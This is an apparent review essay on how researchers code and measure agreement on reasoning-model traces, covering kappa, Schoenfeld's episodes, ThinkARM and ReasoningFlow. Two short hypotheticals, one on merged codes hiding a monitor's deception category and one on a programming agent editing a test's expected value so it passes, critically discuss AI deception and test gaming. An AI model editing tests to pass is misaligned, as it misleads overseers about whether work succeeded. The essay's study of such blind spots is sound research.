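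The annotators had probably already read dozens of style checks without naming them, perhaps treating them as assertions that the solution was right. In the final counts, one common combination of actions that includes a style check accounts for 52 of the 1,150 traces, so a random 725 traces would contain about 33 examples of it. Anyone who adds a category this late should code the earlier traces for it. The kappa of 0.71 is for a scheme with 14 actions and doesn't show whether people agree about style checks.

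The figure has other limits. The annotators recorded which actions a trace contained, so they could agree that it contained an edge case while having different sentences in mind. Although the 425 traces came from new tasks, they came from the same five models. Alibaba's Qwen team made four of these, and the fifth is built on a Qwen model.

Some definitions also limit what researchers can conclude from the codes. "Compare solutions" and "explore alternatives" can look identical, and Halim and colleagues distinguish them by whether the model has already written code. Researchers therefore can't use these two codes to show that models weigh their options before writing code. Labelling "7" a computation because it follows a carry creates the same problem.

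The phases also resemble those in a software development textbook. Halim and colleagues conclude that the models mostly follow "a human-like coding workflow". That may well be true, but categories found in transcripts still depend on the reader, and two programmers would be likely to name what they read after their own working habits.

The differences between models seem more informative, because the same categories applied to all of them. DeepSeek-R1-7B compared solutions, recognized ambiguity, identified edge cases and explored alternatives in only 15–46% of its traces, depending on the action, while the other models did so in over 80%.

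Relating the actions to success is harder. Creating unit tests had a weak positive correlation with correct code, even though the models had to work out the results without running the tests. Recognizing ambiguity had a weak negative correlation. Halim and colleagues suggest that models respond to ambiguity by making assumptions, which may be wrong. But a vague task would make a model more likely to mention ambiguity, and more likely to fail even if it didn't mention it, so telling a model to stop noticing ambiguity would probably not help.

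### Revising a scheme when coders disagree

A low kappa doesn't show what is wrong with a scheme. The coders may see different things in the text, or they may see the same things but have no rule for turning them into one code.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found a way to tell these apart. They studied cases where formal logic and everyday reasoning diverge. For example, if you ought to recycle a plastic bottle, standard formal logic lets you conclude that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home, a conclusion most people would reject. Two annotators read 34 traces from each of two related Qwen models, a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model prompted to think step by step, and labelled each trace formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined.

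Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the non-reasoning model. Most of the disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed", but not all. The non-reasoning model's trace about the bottle contained both an objection that burning plastic is bad for health and the environment and the logical rule that if P is true, then "P or Q" is true. One annotator labelled the trace "everyday" and the other labelled it "mixed".

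The annotators had also answered three yes/no questions about each trace: whether it contained explicitly logical language, explicit appeals to everyday interpretation, or explicit uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used these answers to relabel the traces by a fixed rule. A trace with only logical cues became formal, one with only everyday cues became everyday, one with both became conflict, and anything else became undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the non-reasoning one.

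They conclude that the annotators mostly saw the same cues in the reasoning model's traces but disagreed about how to combine them, which a rule can settle. Such a rule can't help much with the non-reasoning model, because the annotators still disagreed about which cues were there.

The diagnosis is sensible, but the numbers are small. If chance agreement was about one third under both versions, each additional match among 34 traces adds about 0.04 to kappa. The improvement is then four or five more matching traces for the reasoning model and one for the other model. Even 0.48 is well below the level Krippendorff would accept for tentative conclusions.

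The labels also changed meaning. "Formal" was originally a judgement about what the reasoning was based on, but it came to mean that the trace contained logical wording and no everyday wording. "Undetermined" originally meant that the trace expressed uncertainty, but a trace could now get this label for having no explicit cues. The rebuilt labels are more consistent but may be less valid, like a "verify" code that looks for the word "check".

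### Why agreement has to be measured again

Ozeki and colleagues calculated both sets of kappas on the same traces. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did the same in a pilot for *BIASTRACE*, and their figures show how much a revision can appear to improve agreement. Their scheme covers traces in which a model answers questions that invite a stereotype, and each label is a yes or no for the whole trace. Two of the researchers labelled 12 traces, rewrote the instructions, definitions and examples, and calculated agreement again on the same 12. They later tested a model judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, against human labels on about 100 traces.

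| Label | Two people, before revision | Two people, after revision, same 12 traces | Model judge against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside demographic knowledge | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Group assumption | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Overthinking | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Meta reflection | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Bias acknowledgement | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Outside topical knowledge | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
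| Missing logic | none | none | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The kappa for "meta reflection", which means that the model comments on the question itself or why someone is asking it, rose from 0 to a perfect 1. The new instructions may be that good, but high agreement on these 12 traces doesn't show that the two coders would agree on new ones. After discussing the traces, they knew which ones they had disagreed about and what they had decided, and they could write an example into the codebook to cover each. They could then agree by remembering or following their own decisions.

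Even 12 fresh traces would have been too few. Two coders who disagreed on one trace in five would still have about a 7% chance of agreeing on all 12, and the chance would be about 28% if they disagreed on one in ten. Ramineni and colleagues had the same two people label 100 traces independently and describe the agreement as strong, but the kappas they report for the two people come from the pilot.

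The same caution applies to testing an automatic coder. Ramineni and colleagues used 21 traces to choose the judge and its prompt and kept the rest for a final test, which is good practice. But the kappas they report for the judge cover the full set, including those 21 traces, which may make the judge look slightly better than it is.

A safer procedure is to divide the traces into batches at the start. Coders develop the codebook on one batch and measure agreement on another. If agreement is poor, they can study the disagreements and revise the codebook, but they then need a third batch to test it, because they based the revision on the second. They should report the agreement from the last batch, coded after the last change, and recode the earlier batches with the final codebook.

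Testing a coding scheme on new traces from the same model may not be enough. "Overthinking", which includes returning to the same answer options more than three times, was the strongest predictor of stereotyped wrong answers in two Qwen3 models. Ramineni and colleagues found no overthinking in GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, compared with several hundred for the Qwen3 models. An evaluation prompt based on the scheme still predicted stereotyped answers better than the existing methods they tested, but less well than it had for Qwen3.

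### What a dropped category takes with it

Ramineni and colleagues dropped "missing logic" and "unresolved" because the judge's kappa was below 0.3. They wanted the judge to label about 250,000 traces, and at that scale labels this poor would have been mostly noise. But the low kappas measure a model's agreement with people, so they don't show that people can't recognize these categories. The two people agreed perfectly on "unresolved" by the end of the pilot, though that may not mean much. They never found a case of "missing logic" in the 12 traces, so they couldn't calculate a kappa for it.

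Both labels would have been useful. Ramineni and colleagues argue that biased answers often come from reasoning that contains no openly biased language. Traces that skip a step on the way to a stereotype, or reach an answer without settling the question, are obvious places to look for such reasoning. Without the two labels, the analysis can't detect whether either pattern is linked to biased answers. It may even attribute the effect of unsettled reasoning to overthinking, since a trace that never settles the question has probably gone back and forth a lot and would tend to be labeled that way.

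Merging categories can hide a loss more thoroughly, because the agreement figures usually improve. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 1,000 segments as plans to deceive the user and 190 as ordinary plans. They agree on only 4 of the deceptive plans, and each codes the other's remaining 6 as ordinary plans. They also disagree on whether another 20 segments contain a plan. Kappa for the whole scheme is about 0.90, and merging the two kinds of plan raises it to 0.94. Kappa for deception against everything else is only 0.39, but the merged scheme hides this because it no longer records deception.

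A monitor using the merged scheme would have lost the deception category, the one that mattered. The researchers could instead keep the category, report its kappa separately and try splitting it into narrower yes/no questions, such as whether the segment proposes telling the user something false. Meanwhile, a person could read every segment that either coder marked as deceptive, 16 out of 1,000 in this example.

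## Schoenfeld's episodes applied to reasoning models

Researchers who build categories from one set of traces, as Halim and colleagues did for programming, have little to compare their results with. They can instead borrow a scheme that researchers have already used to study people. A well-known one for mathematics comes from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematician who moved into education research. *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) describes the "managerial" side of problem solving, such as choosing an approach or giving one up. AI researchers cite the version in his 1985 book, *Mathematical Problem Solving*.

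### What the videotapes showed

Schoenfeld videotaped college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems. He divided each session into episodes, which are stretches of time spent on one kind of activity: reading the problem, analyzing it, exploring (a looser search for something that might help), planning, implementing a plan, or verifying the result. He then drew a timeline with the six activities on one axis and minutes on the other.

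The slides for a talk called *Learning to Think Mathematically* describe two students who had to choose points on a circle to make the triangle with the largest area. They guessed that it was equilateral, started computing its area and were still computing 20 minutes later. When Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

Schoenfeld's 1992 review, *Learning to think mathematically*, reports that in about 60% of the attempts in his collection of more than a hundred tapes, students read the problem, picked a direction quickly and stuck to it whatever happened. A mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem spent more than half his time making sense of it and commented aloud on his progress, for example "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here." He solved the problem, although he had fewer of the necessary facts at hand than most of the students.

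Schoenfeld concluded that students often fail because they manage their knowledge badly. In his problem-solving course, he kept asking students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern, and students solved more problems. The course also taught them to discuss their reasons aloud, so changes of direction were probably easier to spot in the later recordings. That might explain a little of the drop, but not why students solved more problems.

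### How well people can code the episodes

Scott (1994), in *Profiles of Some Non-Routine Problem Solving Episodes*, found that reliable coding was not as easy to achieve as Schoenfeld thought. Scott tried Schoenfeld's scheme on people investigating which numbers are sums of consecutive whole numbers (e.g. 9 = 4 + 5).

Scott's main difficulty was separating "analyze" from "plan" and "implement". One participant, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, chose an algebraic approach as soon as he had read the problem and worked through it without stating a plan. The participant could have been analyzing the problem or carrying out an unstated plan. Scott coded such passages as analysis by default and admitted that this "merely avoids the ambiguity". He suggested that the difficulty may arise because analysis viewed in "microscopic" detail can look like a series of small plans,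 each carried out immediately.

The same man often fell silent for 10 to 20 seconds just before he changed activity, so the transcript lacked the decisions that interested Schoenfeld most. The man almost solved the problem with little visible control. A doctoral student who announced every change of activity made the least progress, because he never thought to look for a pattern in the first few examples. Scott discusses only these two experts and a pair of novices, and gives no agreement coefficient. He says the choice between the ambiguous codes made little difference to his conclusions.

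Others have applied the scheme to more people, usually after changing it. In *Process regulation in problem solving*, Rott used an adapted version on about 100 attempts by fifth graders and found a strong link between poor regulation and failure. In *A descriptive phase model of problem-solving processes*, Rott, Specht and Knipping (2021) list several later models, including one that merges understanding with planning and one that has ten phases. AI researchers were therefore borrowing from several related schemes that had no agreed set of categories.

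### Coding DeepSeek-R1 sentence by sentence

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025) applied the scheme to traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answering mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. People coded 38 traces, two for each of 19 skills, containing 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences in total. The researchers kept the six categories and added "monitor".

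| Code | What the sentence does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| read | restates the question | "We are given..." |
| analyze | recalls theory or makes a firm inference | "According to the Pythagorean theorem..." |
| plan | announces the next step | "Next, we will..." |
| implement | carries out a calculation | "Substituting x = 3..." |
| explore | floats an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try..." |
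| verify | judges whether a result is right | "Let me double-check..." |
| monitor | pauses or changes direction, with little content | "But wait, hold on." |

The unit is a sentence, which is much smaller than Schoenfeld's episodes, which could last for minutes. A sentence may be a single line of arithmetic, so Scott's warning about microscopic detail applies. The codebook excludes concrete calculation from "analyze", but its list of easily misunderstood cases puts calculating the slope of a line there because the model isn't following a predefined procedure. Scott had the same trouble in 1994.

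The new codebook's "monitor" category is also narrower than its name suggests, because it is reserved for short interjections. Schoenfeld marked comments about the state of the solution on his time lines, such as the mathematician's remark that he needed only one more technique to finish. In the new codebook, that remark would probably be coded as "plan".

The most common changes of code were from "read" to "analyze", "plan" to "implement" and "explore" to "analyze". Li, Zhang and colleagues see a strong alignment with human behaviour, but they have no human figures to compare with, and many of Schoenfeld's students skipped analysis. The SAT questions may also not be a good test of his theory. He observed that students generally don't show the pattern of stubbornly pursuing one approach on routine exercises, because they can tell from the context which method to use.

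### Planning in the middle of a check

Model traces are often so detailed that one activity happens inside another. A model may spend several paragraphs checking its answer and, within them, plan how to do the check. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this "Plan during Verify" and handle it by coding each trace twice. Coders first label every paragraph as "general" (the main attempt at a solution), "explore" or "verify", and then give every sentence one of the seven codes. An invented two-paragraph trace about the equation 3x − 4 = 11 illustrates the result.

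| Sentence | Sentence code | Paragraph code |
|---|---|---|
| We need the x that makes 3x − 4 equal 11. | read | general |
| Adding 4 gives 3x = 15, so x is 5. | implement | general |
| Let me double-check. | verify | verify |
| I'll work out the left side first. | plan | verify |
| 3 times 5 is 15, and 15 minus 4 is 11. | implement | verify |
| That matches. | verify | verify |

A coder using only sentence codes has to label the fourth sentence as either a plan or part of a check, and either label leaves out information. The fifth sentence carries out the check, but only its paragraph code shows this.

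In the codebook, every paragraph of a check counts as "verify", even one that contains only algebra. A small detour doesn't change a paragraph's code. If the model tries two ways of solving 3x = 6 in the middle of a long solution, the exploration is coded only at the sentence level.

This seems a good answer to the problem, though a paragraph's code depends partly on its position. "General" normally covers only the first attempt, and later paragraphs should normally be coded "explore" or "verify". The coding rules therefore partly fix the order of attempt and check, much as Halim and colleagues' definitions fixed an order for comparing solutions. Two levels may also be too few for long traces, where a model might plan a check on an idea it is only exploring.

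Li, Zhang and colleagues say they trained the human coders until intercoder reliability reached "a certain level", but they give no figure for agreement between the coders in the paper or its appendices, which print both codebooks in full. This is a serious omission because every later test of a model coder in the paper uses the hand-coded traces as its gold set.

### What a codebook does for a model coder

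The researchers gave three models the coding task under four conditions: a bare prompt, one with coded examples, one with the codebook, and one with both. The figures are the share of the models' codes that match the human codes.

| Model coder | Unit | Bare prompt | Examples | Codebook | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | paragraph | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | sentence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
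| Gemini 2.0 Flash | paragraph | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | sentence | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | paragraph | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | sentence | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The codebook helped every model, and far more with paragraphs than with sentences. This is probably because the paragraph codes rely on conventions that are hard to guess from the code names, such as the rule that plain algebra inside a check counts as "verify", whereas a model can roughly guess what a "plan" sentence is. Examples alone helped less than the codebook in every row, and adding them to the codebook made Gemini slightly worse. When time is short, writing down the rules seems more useful than collecting examples.

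GPT-4.1 did better in another test, with an accuracy of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.76. This test used the same model and type of prompt as the last column of the table, but only the 30% of sentences that the researchers had set aside for testing. To average 0.68 overall, GPT-4.1 would have had to score about 0.63 on the rest. The researchers don't explain the gap. The test traces may have been easier, but the kappa of 0.76 probably overstates agreement across the whole set.

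Its three most frequent errors on the test sentences were coding "analyze" as "verify" (4.8% of all sentences), "implement" as "verify" (3.2%) and "analyze" as "explore" (2.3%). Some of these errors are understandable. For example, the codebook counts "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as "analyze" because it is a small check made in passing.

GPT-4.1's errors don't cancel out. The published figures add up to about 28% of sentences coded as "verify" by GPT-4.1 and about 20% by people. Anyone using GPT-4.1 to measure how much DeepSeek-R1 checks its work would have overestimated by about two fifths, even assuming that the sentences people coded as "verify" do check something. The researchers also trained BERT, a much smaller and older model, on the other 70% of the sentences. Its kappa was lower, at 0.67, but it overestimated the share of "verify" sentences by only about one percentage point.

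### ThinkARM and its gold set

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (December 2025) scaled the method up in a framework called ThinkARM. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 15 models to 100 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The responses contained 410,991 sentences in total. They also added an eighth code, "answer", for sentences that state an answer to the whole problem.

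They dropped the paragraph codes because a single level makes it easier to combine and compare models, and they present this as a trade-off. Without those codes, a plan to check something could again be coded as either "plan" or "verify".

For the gold set, people coded every response to nine of the problems. The researchers report 7,067 sentences, but their error tables add up to 7,799, and only that total reproduces the reported accuracy. They don't report agreement between human coders here either. They chose GPT-5 to code everything because it matched the human codes with a kappa of 0.83, though GPT-4.1 scored about the same. The totals below come from adding up the error tables.

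| Code | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 1,561 |
| implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 2,670 |
| verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 855 |
| monitor | 445 | 392 | 521 |
| Kappa with people, all codes | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two models have the same kappa to two decimal places, but GPT-5 labels 46% more sentences "verify" than GPT-4.1 does, so using the other coder would have noticeably changed the estimate of how much reasoning models check. Researchers could roughly correct for this by comparing the total for each code with the human total. But GPT-4.1 overcounted checking in the SAT traces and undercounted it here, so a correction worked out on one dataset may not carry over to the next.

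GPT-5's most frequent error was coding "analyze" as "implement", which it did 225 times. The revised codebook doesn't help distinguish the two, because its entry for "plan" assigns sentences like "Let's denote..." to "analyze", while its entry for "implement" lists "Let's denote x=10..." as a sign of "implement".

### When the episodes occur

Li, Fan and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and looked at where each code was most common. In models that write out their reasoning, "read", "analyze", "plan" and "explore" were most common early on. "Implement" peaked in the middle, and "verify" rose steadily towards the end. "Monitor" was more common at both ends than in the middle, and "answer" was rare until near the end. The researchers call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat".

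Some of this pattern follows from how the codes were defined and assigned. The codebook describes "read" as usually the initial phase, and GPT-5 was given the earlier text and codes when it assigned the next one. An answer also has to come after some work. The gradual rise in "verify" is more informative, because a model could have checked only at the end or after each step.

The pattern also shows each code relative to its own total. "Verify" becomes more common late in a trace, but it accounts for only about 10% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens overall, compared with 36% for "implement".

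These proportions can change a lot with the task. The researchers also tested the models on 50 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The share of tokens coded as "verify" rose from 11% on the olympiad problems to 56% on GSM8K for Qwen-3-32B with its reasoning mode on, but fell from 10% to 8% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen may check easy problems excessively, but GPT-5 may also be coding these traces less accurately, since the gold set contains no GSM8K problems.

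### What follows exploration

Li, Fan and colleagues analyzed 500 traces from five open models to find out which patterns go with correct answers. For each trace, they calculated its length, the share of tokens in each code, and how often each of the 64 (8 × 8) possible transitions between consecutive codes occurred. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from a weighted sum of these features. A penalty on large weights pushed many of them to zero.

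A positive weight below means that the feature goes with correct answers when the other features are held constant.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| "explore" followed by "monitor" | +0.41 |
| "explore" followed by "analyze" | +0.31 |
| "explore" followed by "answer" | −0.41 |
| "explore" followed by "verify" | −0.45 |
| share of tokens spent on "explore" | −0.54 |

On their reading, a model does better when it pauses or rethinks the problem after a tentative idea, and worse when it jumps to an answer or tests the idea before developing it. This fits Schoenfeld's account of people quite well, since his students failed when they committed early and didn't reconsider.

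The paper also says that incorrect solutions tend to go straight from exploring to executing. The regression doesn't support this part, since "explore" followed by "implement" has no weight. A long run of "implement" sentences is associated with wrong answers, which is close to the claim but doesn't involve exploration.

I would be cautious about using any of these patterns to improve a model. Hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more failure, and the regression doesn't include a measure of difficulty. The paper also doesn't report how well the regression predicts correctness on new traces. The result depends on small differences in wording, too. Following "explore" with "monitor" is the best sign of a correct answer in the table, and following it with "verify" is one of the worst, but GPT-5 chose "verify" for 12% of the sentences that humans coded as "monitor".

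### Models with hidden traces

Seven of the 15 models are reasoning models whose traces anyone can read. Another five responded without a separate reasoning trace. The remaining three, o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are reasoning models whose developers don't release the full trace, so Li, Fan and colleagues could code only their final responses.

| Model | Text coded | Average tokens | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify |
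|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | trace and answer | 9,250 | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning on | trace and answer | 12,931 | 26% | 37% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen-3-32B, reasoning off | answer | 2,649 | 13% | 66% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | answer | 690 | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% |
| o1-mini | answer, trace hidden | 563 | 23% | 42% | 1% | 4% |
| o3-mini | answer, trace hidden | 1,027 | 32% | 35% | 1% | 5% |

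The figures for o1-mini and o3-mini show almost no exploration, but they cover only the models' answers. Both models may have explored at length in reasoning traces that nobody outside OpenAI could read. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and describe the figures as properties of the visible output. Still, a ranking of all 15 models by how much they explore or check would partly reflect how much text each developer releases.

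The two Qwen rows make a fairer comparison because they show the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning off, exploration falls from 12% to 1% and checking from 11% to 3%. A researcher comparing models from different companies could also compare only their final answers, which would at least be the same kind of text.

### Using the scheme on shortened traces

Developers have several ways of training models to write shorter traces, which take less compute. Li, Fan and colleagues compared three of these on a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The original model's traces averaged 9,897 tokens, with 11% labelled "verify". A method called L1 cut the average to 2,437 tokens and the "verify" share to 7%, so checking fell from 1,131 tokens to 170. Another method, by Arora and Zanette, cut the average to 5,312 tokens but kept the share at 10%. Total token counts alone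 would not show that L1 cut checking more sharply than the rest of the trace.

The approach was still in use in September 2026. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict their own confidence partway through a problem, without rewarding them for brevity. The models produced 10–19% fewer tokens on average with about the same accuracy. The researchers also analysed the models' reasoning episodes and found that the mix of activities stayed much the same. Two of them had also worked on ThinkARM, so this is only weak evidence that the method has spread beyond the people who developed it.

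A model can check less even when its mix of episodes stays the same. If a trace becomes 19% shorter and the share of "verify" stays at 10%, the model writes 19% less checking. Researchers should report token counts as well as percentages, as the ThinkARM tables do.

### What a borrowed scheme brings with it

The main benefit of using Schoenfeld's episodes is that his theory helps researchers decide what to examine in a trace. Schoenfeld cared less about how much people planned than about whether they changed course when an approach was failing. Without his work, researchers might have only counted categories, without examining what follows exploration. The scheme also gives studies a shared vocabulary, and the results for 15 models can at least be compared with each other where the same kind of text was available.

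Comparing studies is harder because the SAT study has seven sentence codes and a paragraph level, while ThinkARM has eight codes on one level and different rules for notation. The kappas of 0.76 and 0.83 therefore come from different schemes as well as different texts. Comparing models with people is harder still, since nobody in either study coded human transcripts sentence by sentence with the new codebooks.

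The labels can also imply assumptions about the model. Schoenfeld's mathematician said he didn't know where to start and then spent two minutes analyzing the problem, which is some evidence that he meant it. A model's "Wait" may be only a habit of style, but coding it as "monitor" treats it as hesitation or reflection. Hosseini and colleagues found that one model went on for a median of 1,766 tokens after first reaching a confidence of at least 0.95 in its current answer, and that further reasoning at such points improved accuracy very little on average. Coders could use a more neutral label, such as "interjection", without losing any information they can see in the trace.

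Finally, the categories were made for mathematics, where the goal is fixed and the main question is how to reach it. Suppose a programming agent has to repair code that fails a test. It writes "Maybe I could change the test instead", then "I'll edit the expected value", and finally "Let me check that it passes now". These sentences would be coded as "explore", "plan" and "verify", so the trace would look like good problem solving, with no sign that the agent had cheated.

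## ReasoningFlow and the problem of where a step begins

Both schemes based on Schoenfeld's episodes give each sentence a single code, but models often write sentences that do two things. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check," which states a result and then announces a check. A coder who can give the sentence only one code will fail to record one of the two.

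Suppose a problem states that 3x − 4 = 47 and asks for x + 1. Apart from that sentence, the paragraph below is invented.

> Adding 4 gives 3x = 51. Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check. 3 times 17 is 51, and 51 minus 4 is 47. That matches. So x + 1 is 18.

How much planning it contains depends on the size of the segments.

| Segment | Number of segments | Segments coded as planning |
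|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 1 | probably none |
| Sentence | 5 | none or 1, depending on the coder |
| Clause | 7 | 1 |
| Clause, but only where the role changes | 6 | 1 |

Coding by paragraph would suggest that the model doesn't plan. Coding by sentence labels 0% or 20% of segments as planning, and coding by clause labels 14%.

The last row is ReasoningFlow's rule. The sentence "3 times 17 is 51, and 51 minus 4 is 47" stays whole because both halves are arithmetic, while the sentence before it splits at the comma. To apply the rule, someone has to identify the function of each clause before deciding where to cut, so they do part of the coding before anyone assigns a label.

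Lee and colleagues also wrote detailed rules for a model that cuts traces into segments. A sentence that starts with a general fact and then reasons from it becomes two segments. If the conclusion comes first and the reason follows, the sentence stays one segment, so whether a thought produces a separate "fact" can depend on word order. The rules also forbid cutting where there is no punctuation. Without the comma before "but", the example sentence would be one segment, and the planned check might disappear from the counts. Such rules probably make cutting more consistent, but a reasoning model that changed only its punctuation could appear to have changed how it reasons.

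### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Researchers call dividing a text into segments "unitizing". An early measure of agreement, Guetzkow's U, compares how many segments two coders found. If they found O1 and O2 segments, U = (O1 − O2) / (O1 + O2), and 0 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, objects that two coders can find the same number of segments without finding the same ones.

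The second and third sentences of the invented paragraph contain 20 words. Suppose coder A keeps the second sentence whole and splits the third, while coder B does the reverse.

| | Length of each segment, in words |
|---|---|
| Coder A | 9, 5, 6 |
| Coder B | 5, 4, 11 |

Each coder has three segments, so U is 0, even though they share only the cut between the sentences. Percent agreement also looks good. The coders make the same decision at 17 of the 19 gaps between words (89%), mostly because nobody would think of cutting at those points.

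Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing compares overlapping segments. When categories are ignored, the disagreement between two segments is the number of words that belong to only one of them. A's 9-word segment overlaps B's first two segments, which leaves 4 and 5 unshared words. B's 11-word segment overlaps A's last two segments, which leaves 6 and 5. The observed disagreement is the average, Do = (4 + 5 + 6 + 5) / 4 = 5.

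The expected disagreement, De, is the average disagreement over all the positions where two segments could meet as one slides past the other. For segments of lengths a and b, the disagreements add up to a² + b² over a + b positions. Summing both over all 15 pairs of the six segments gives De = 1,520 / 200 = 7.6. Alpha is therefore 1 − 5/7.6, or about 0.34, which is very poor agreement.

Alpha can also take the codes into account by counting shared words that the coders labelled differently. If B codes "but I should double-check" as planning and both coders code everything else as reasoning, alpha falls to about 0.28.

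Most researchers don't report anything like this. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier noted in 2015 that fewer studies dealt with unitizing than with categorizing. Krippendorff blames a lack of suitable measures, and he had to withdraw one of his own after a French group found it insensitive to some disagreements.

When researchers test agreement on boundaries and categories separately, boundaries can be the harder part. van Alebeek, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, collected 5,190 written answers from dieters about why they had or hadn't kept to their goals. Two coders first decided how many reasons each answer contained. They agreed on 92% of the answers, but most answers contained only one reason, and kappa was 0.47. The first author then settled the disputed cases, and the same coders sorted the resulting units into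 categories with a kappa of 0.88. The 0.47 measures agreement only on the number of reasons, so, like Guetzkow's U, it doesn't show whether the coders divided the answers in the same places.

Larger units may be harder to agree on than small ones. In *Lifespan effects of current age*, a study of people's life stories, coders who divided transcripts into clauses agreed 96–99% of the time. For longer segments about one event or theme, kappa was 0.80–0.83, even though boundaries one clause apart counted as a match. Percent agreement and kappa are on different scales, but grammar probably helps coders find clauses more than themes. ReasoningFlow is in between, since punctuation limits where a cut can go but the coder has to judge whether to make it.

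### From text to graph

Lee and colleagues call their segments nodes. Each node gets one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. A "fact" is something the model recalls instead of deriving, and a "reflection" is a judgement or feeling about an earlier step. The coder then draws a link to each node from every earlier node it depends on. There are 14 kinds of link.

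| What the links record | Kinds of link |
|---|---|
| how a step comes from earlier ones | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
| where a plan comes from | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack |
| what a reflection says about a step | positive, negative, uncertain |
| whether two distant steps agree | support, attack |

All links run from earlier nodes to later ones, so they can't form a loop, and the result is a directed acyclic graph. The invented paragraph could become the following graph, with the problem as node 0.

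| Node | Text | Label | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding 4 gives 3x = 51. | reasoning | infer, from 0 |
| 2 | Therefore, x should be 17, | reasoning | infer, from 1 |
| 3 | but I should double-check. | planning | verify, from 2 |
| 4 | 3 times 17 is 51, and 51 minus 4 is 47. | reasoning | execute, from 3; infer, from 2 |
| 5 | That matches. | reflection | positive, from 4 |
| 6 | So x + 1 is 18. | conclusion | infer, from 2 |

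The labels alone show a plan and some reasoning. The links show that the plan is to check node 2 and that node 4 carries it out. In the SAT study, recording this took a second layer of paragraph codes. The links also show that the answer comes from nodes 1 and 2, so it would still be right if the model had made a mistake in node 4 and ignored it.

### How well people and models agreed

Four of the researchers coded 31 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, with two coders per trace. Alpha was 0.89 for the labels of 1,657 nodes and 0.92 for links, over 122,630 pairs of nodes that might have been connected. Nearly all pairs have no link, which would inflate percent agreement but not alpha, so 0.92 is a strong result.

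Coders disagreed most often about whether a node was reasoning or something else. One sentence mentions that Z is a midpoint and continues, "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X". One coder labeled it reasoning and the other planning. This kind of disagreement also affects how the links are labeled, because a step that follows from reasoning gets "infer" and a step that carries out a plan gets "execute".

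However, all the coders worked from one segmentation, which one researcher had made by hand. The two alphas show that people agree on labels and links once someone else has decided where the steps are. Nobody tested whether the coders would have divided the traces in the same places.

Standardizing the units first makes it easier to see whether the categories are clear, and *Coding in-depth semistructured interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) recommends doing so before improving the codes. But anyone who applies ReasoningFlow to new traces has to divide them into steps first. The difficulty of coding the midpoint sentence may also be partly a boundary problem, since a coder who was free to divide it might have separated the premise from the plan.

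Poor boundaries can also cause disagreements about labels. *STOP* (2026), which presents a method for pruning long traces, divides them with simple rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and human annotation gave the same main label to 88.9% of 463 segments. Most of the disagreements came from the segmentation, for example when one segment contained both exploration and an interim conclusion. Either label was reasonable, so a better definition of "exploration" wouldn't have helped much.

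Lee and colleagues then used Gemini models to code 1,260 traces from five models for about $2,600. They tested the automatic coders on the 31 hand-coded traces using F1, which combines the share of a coder's labels that are right with the share of the human labels it finds.

| | Alpha, two people | Alpha, best model and people | F1, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Links | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

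The models did nearly as well as people on nodes but much worse on links, where alpha barely passes Krippendorff's lower cut-off. These scores may be slightly inflated, because disagreements on the same 31 traces helped shape the instructions and examples in the prompts. The best model for links also kept failing on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Lee and colleagues coded those with a weaker model, whose F1 for links was 0.58.

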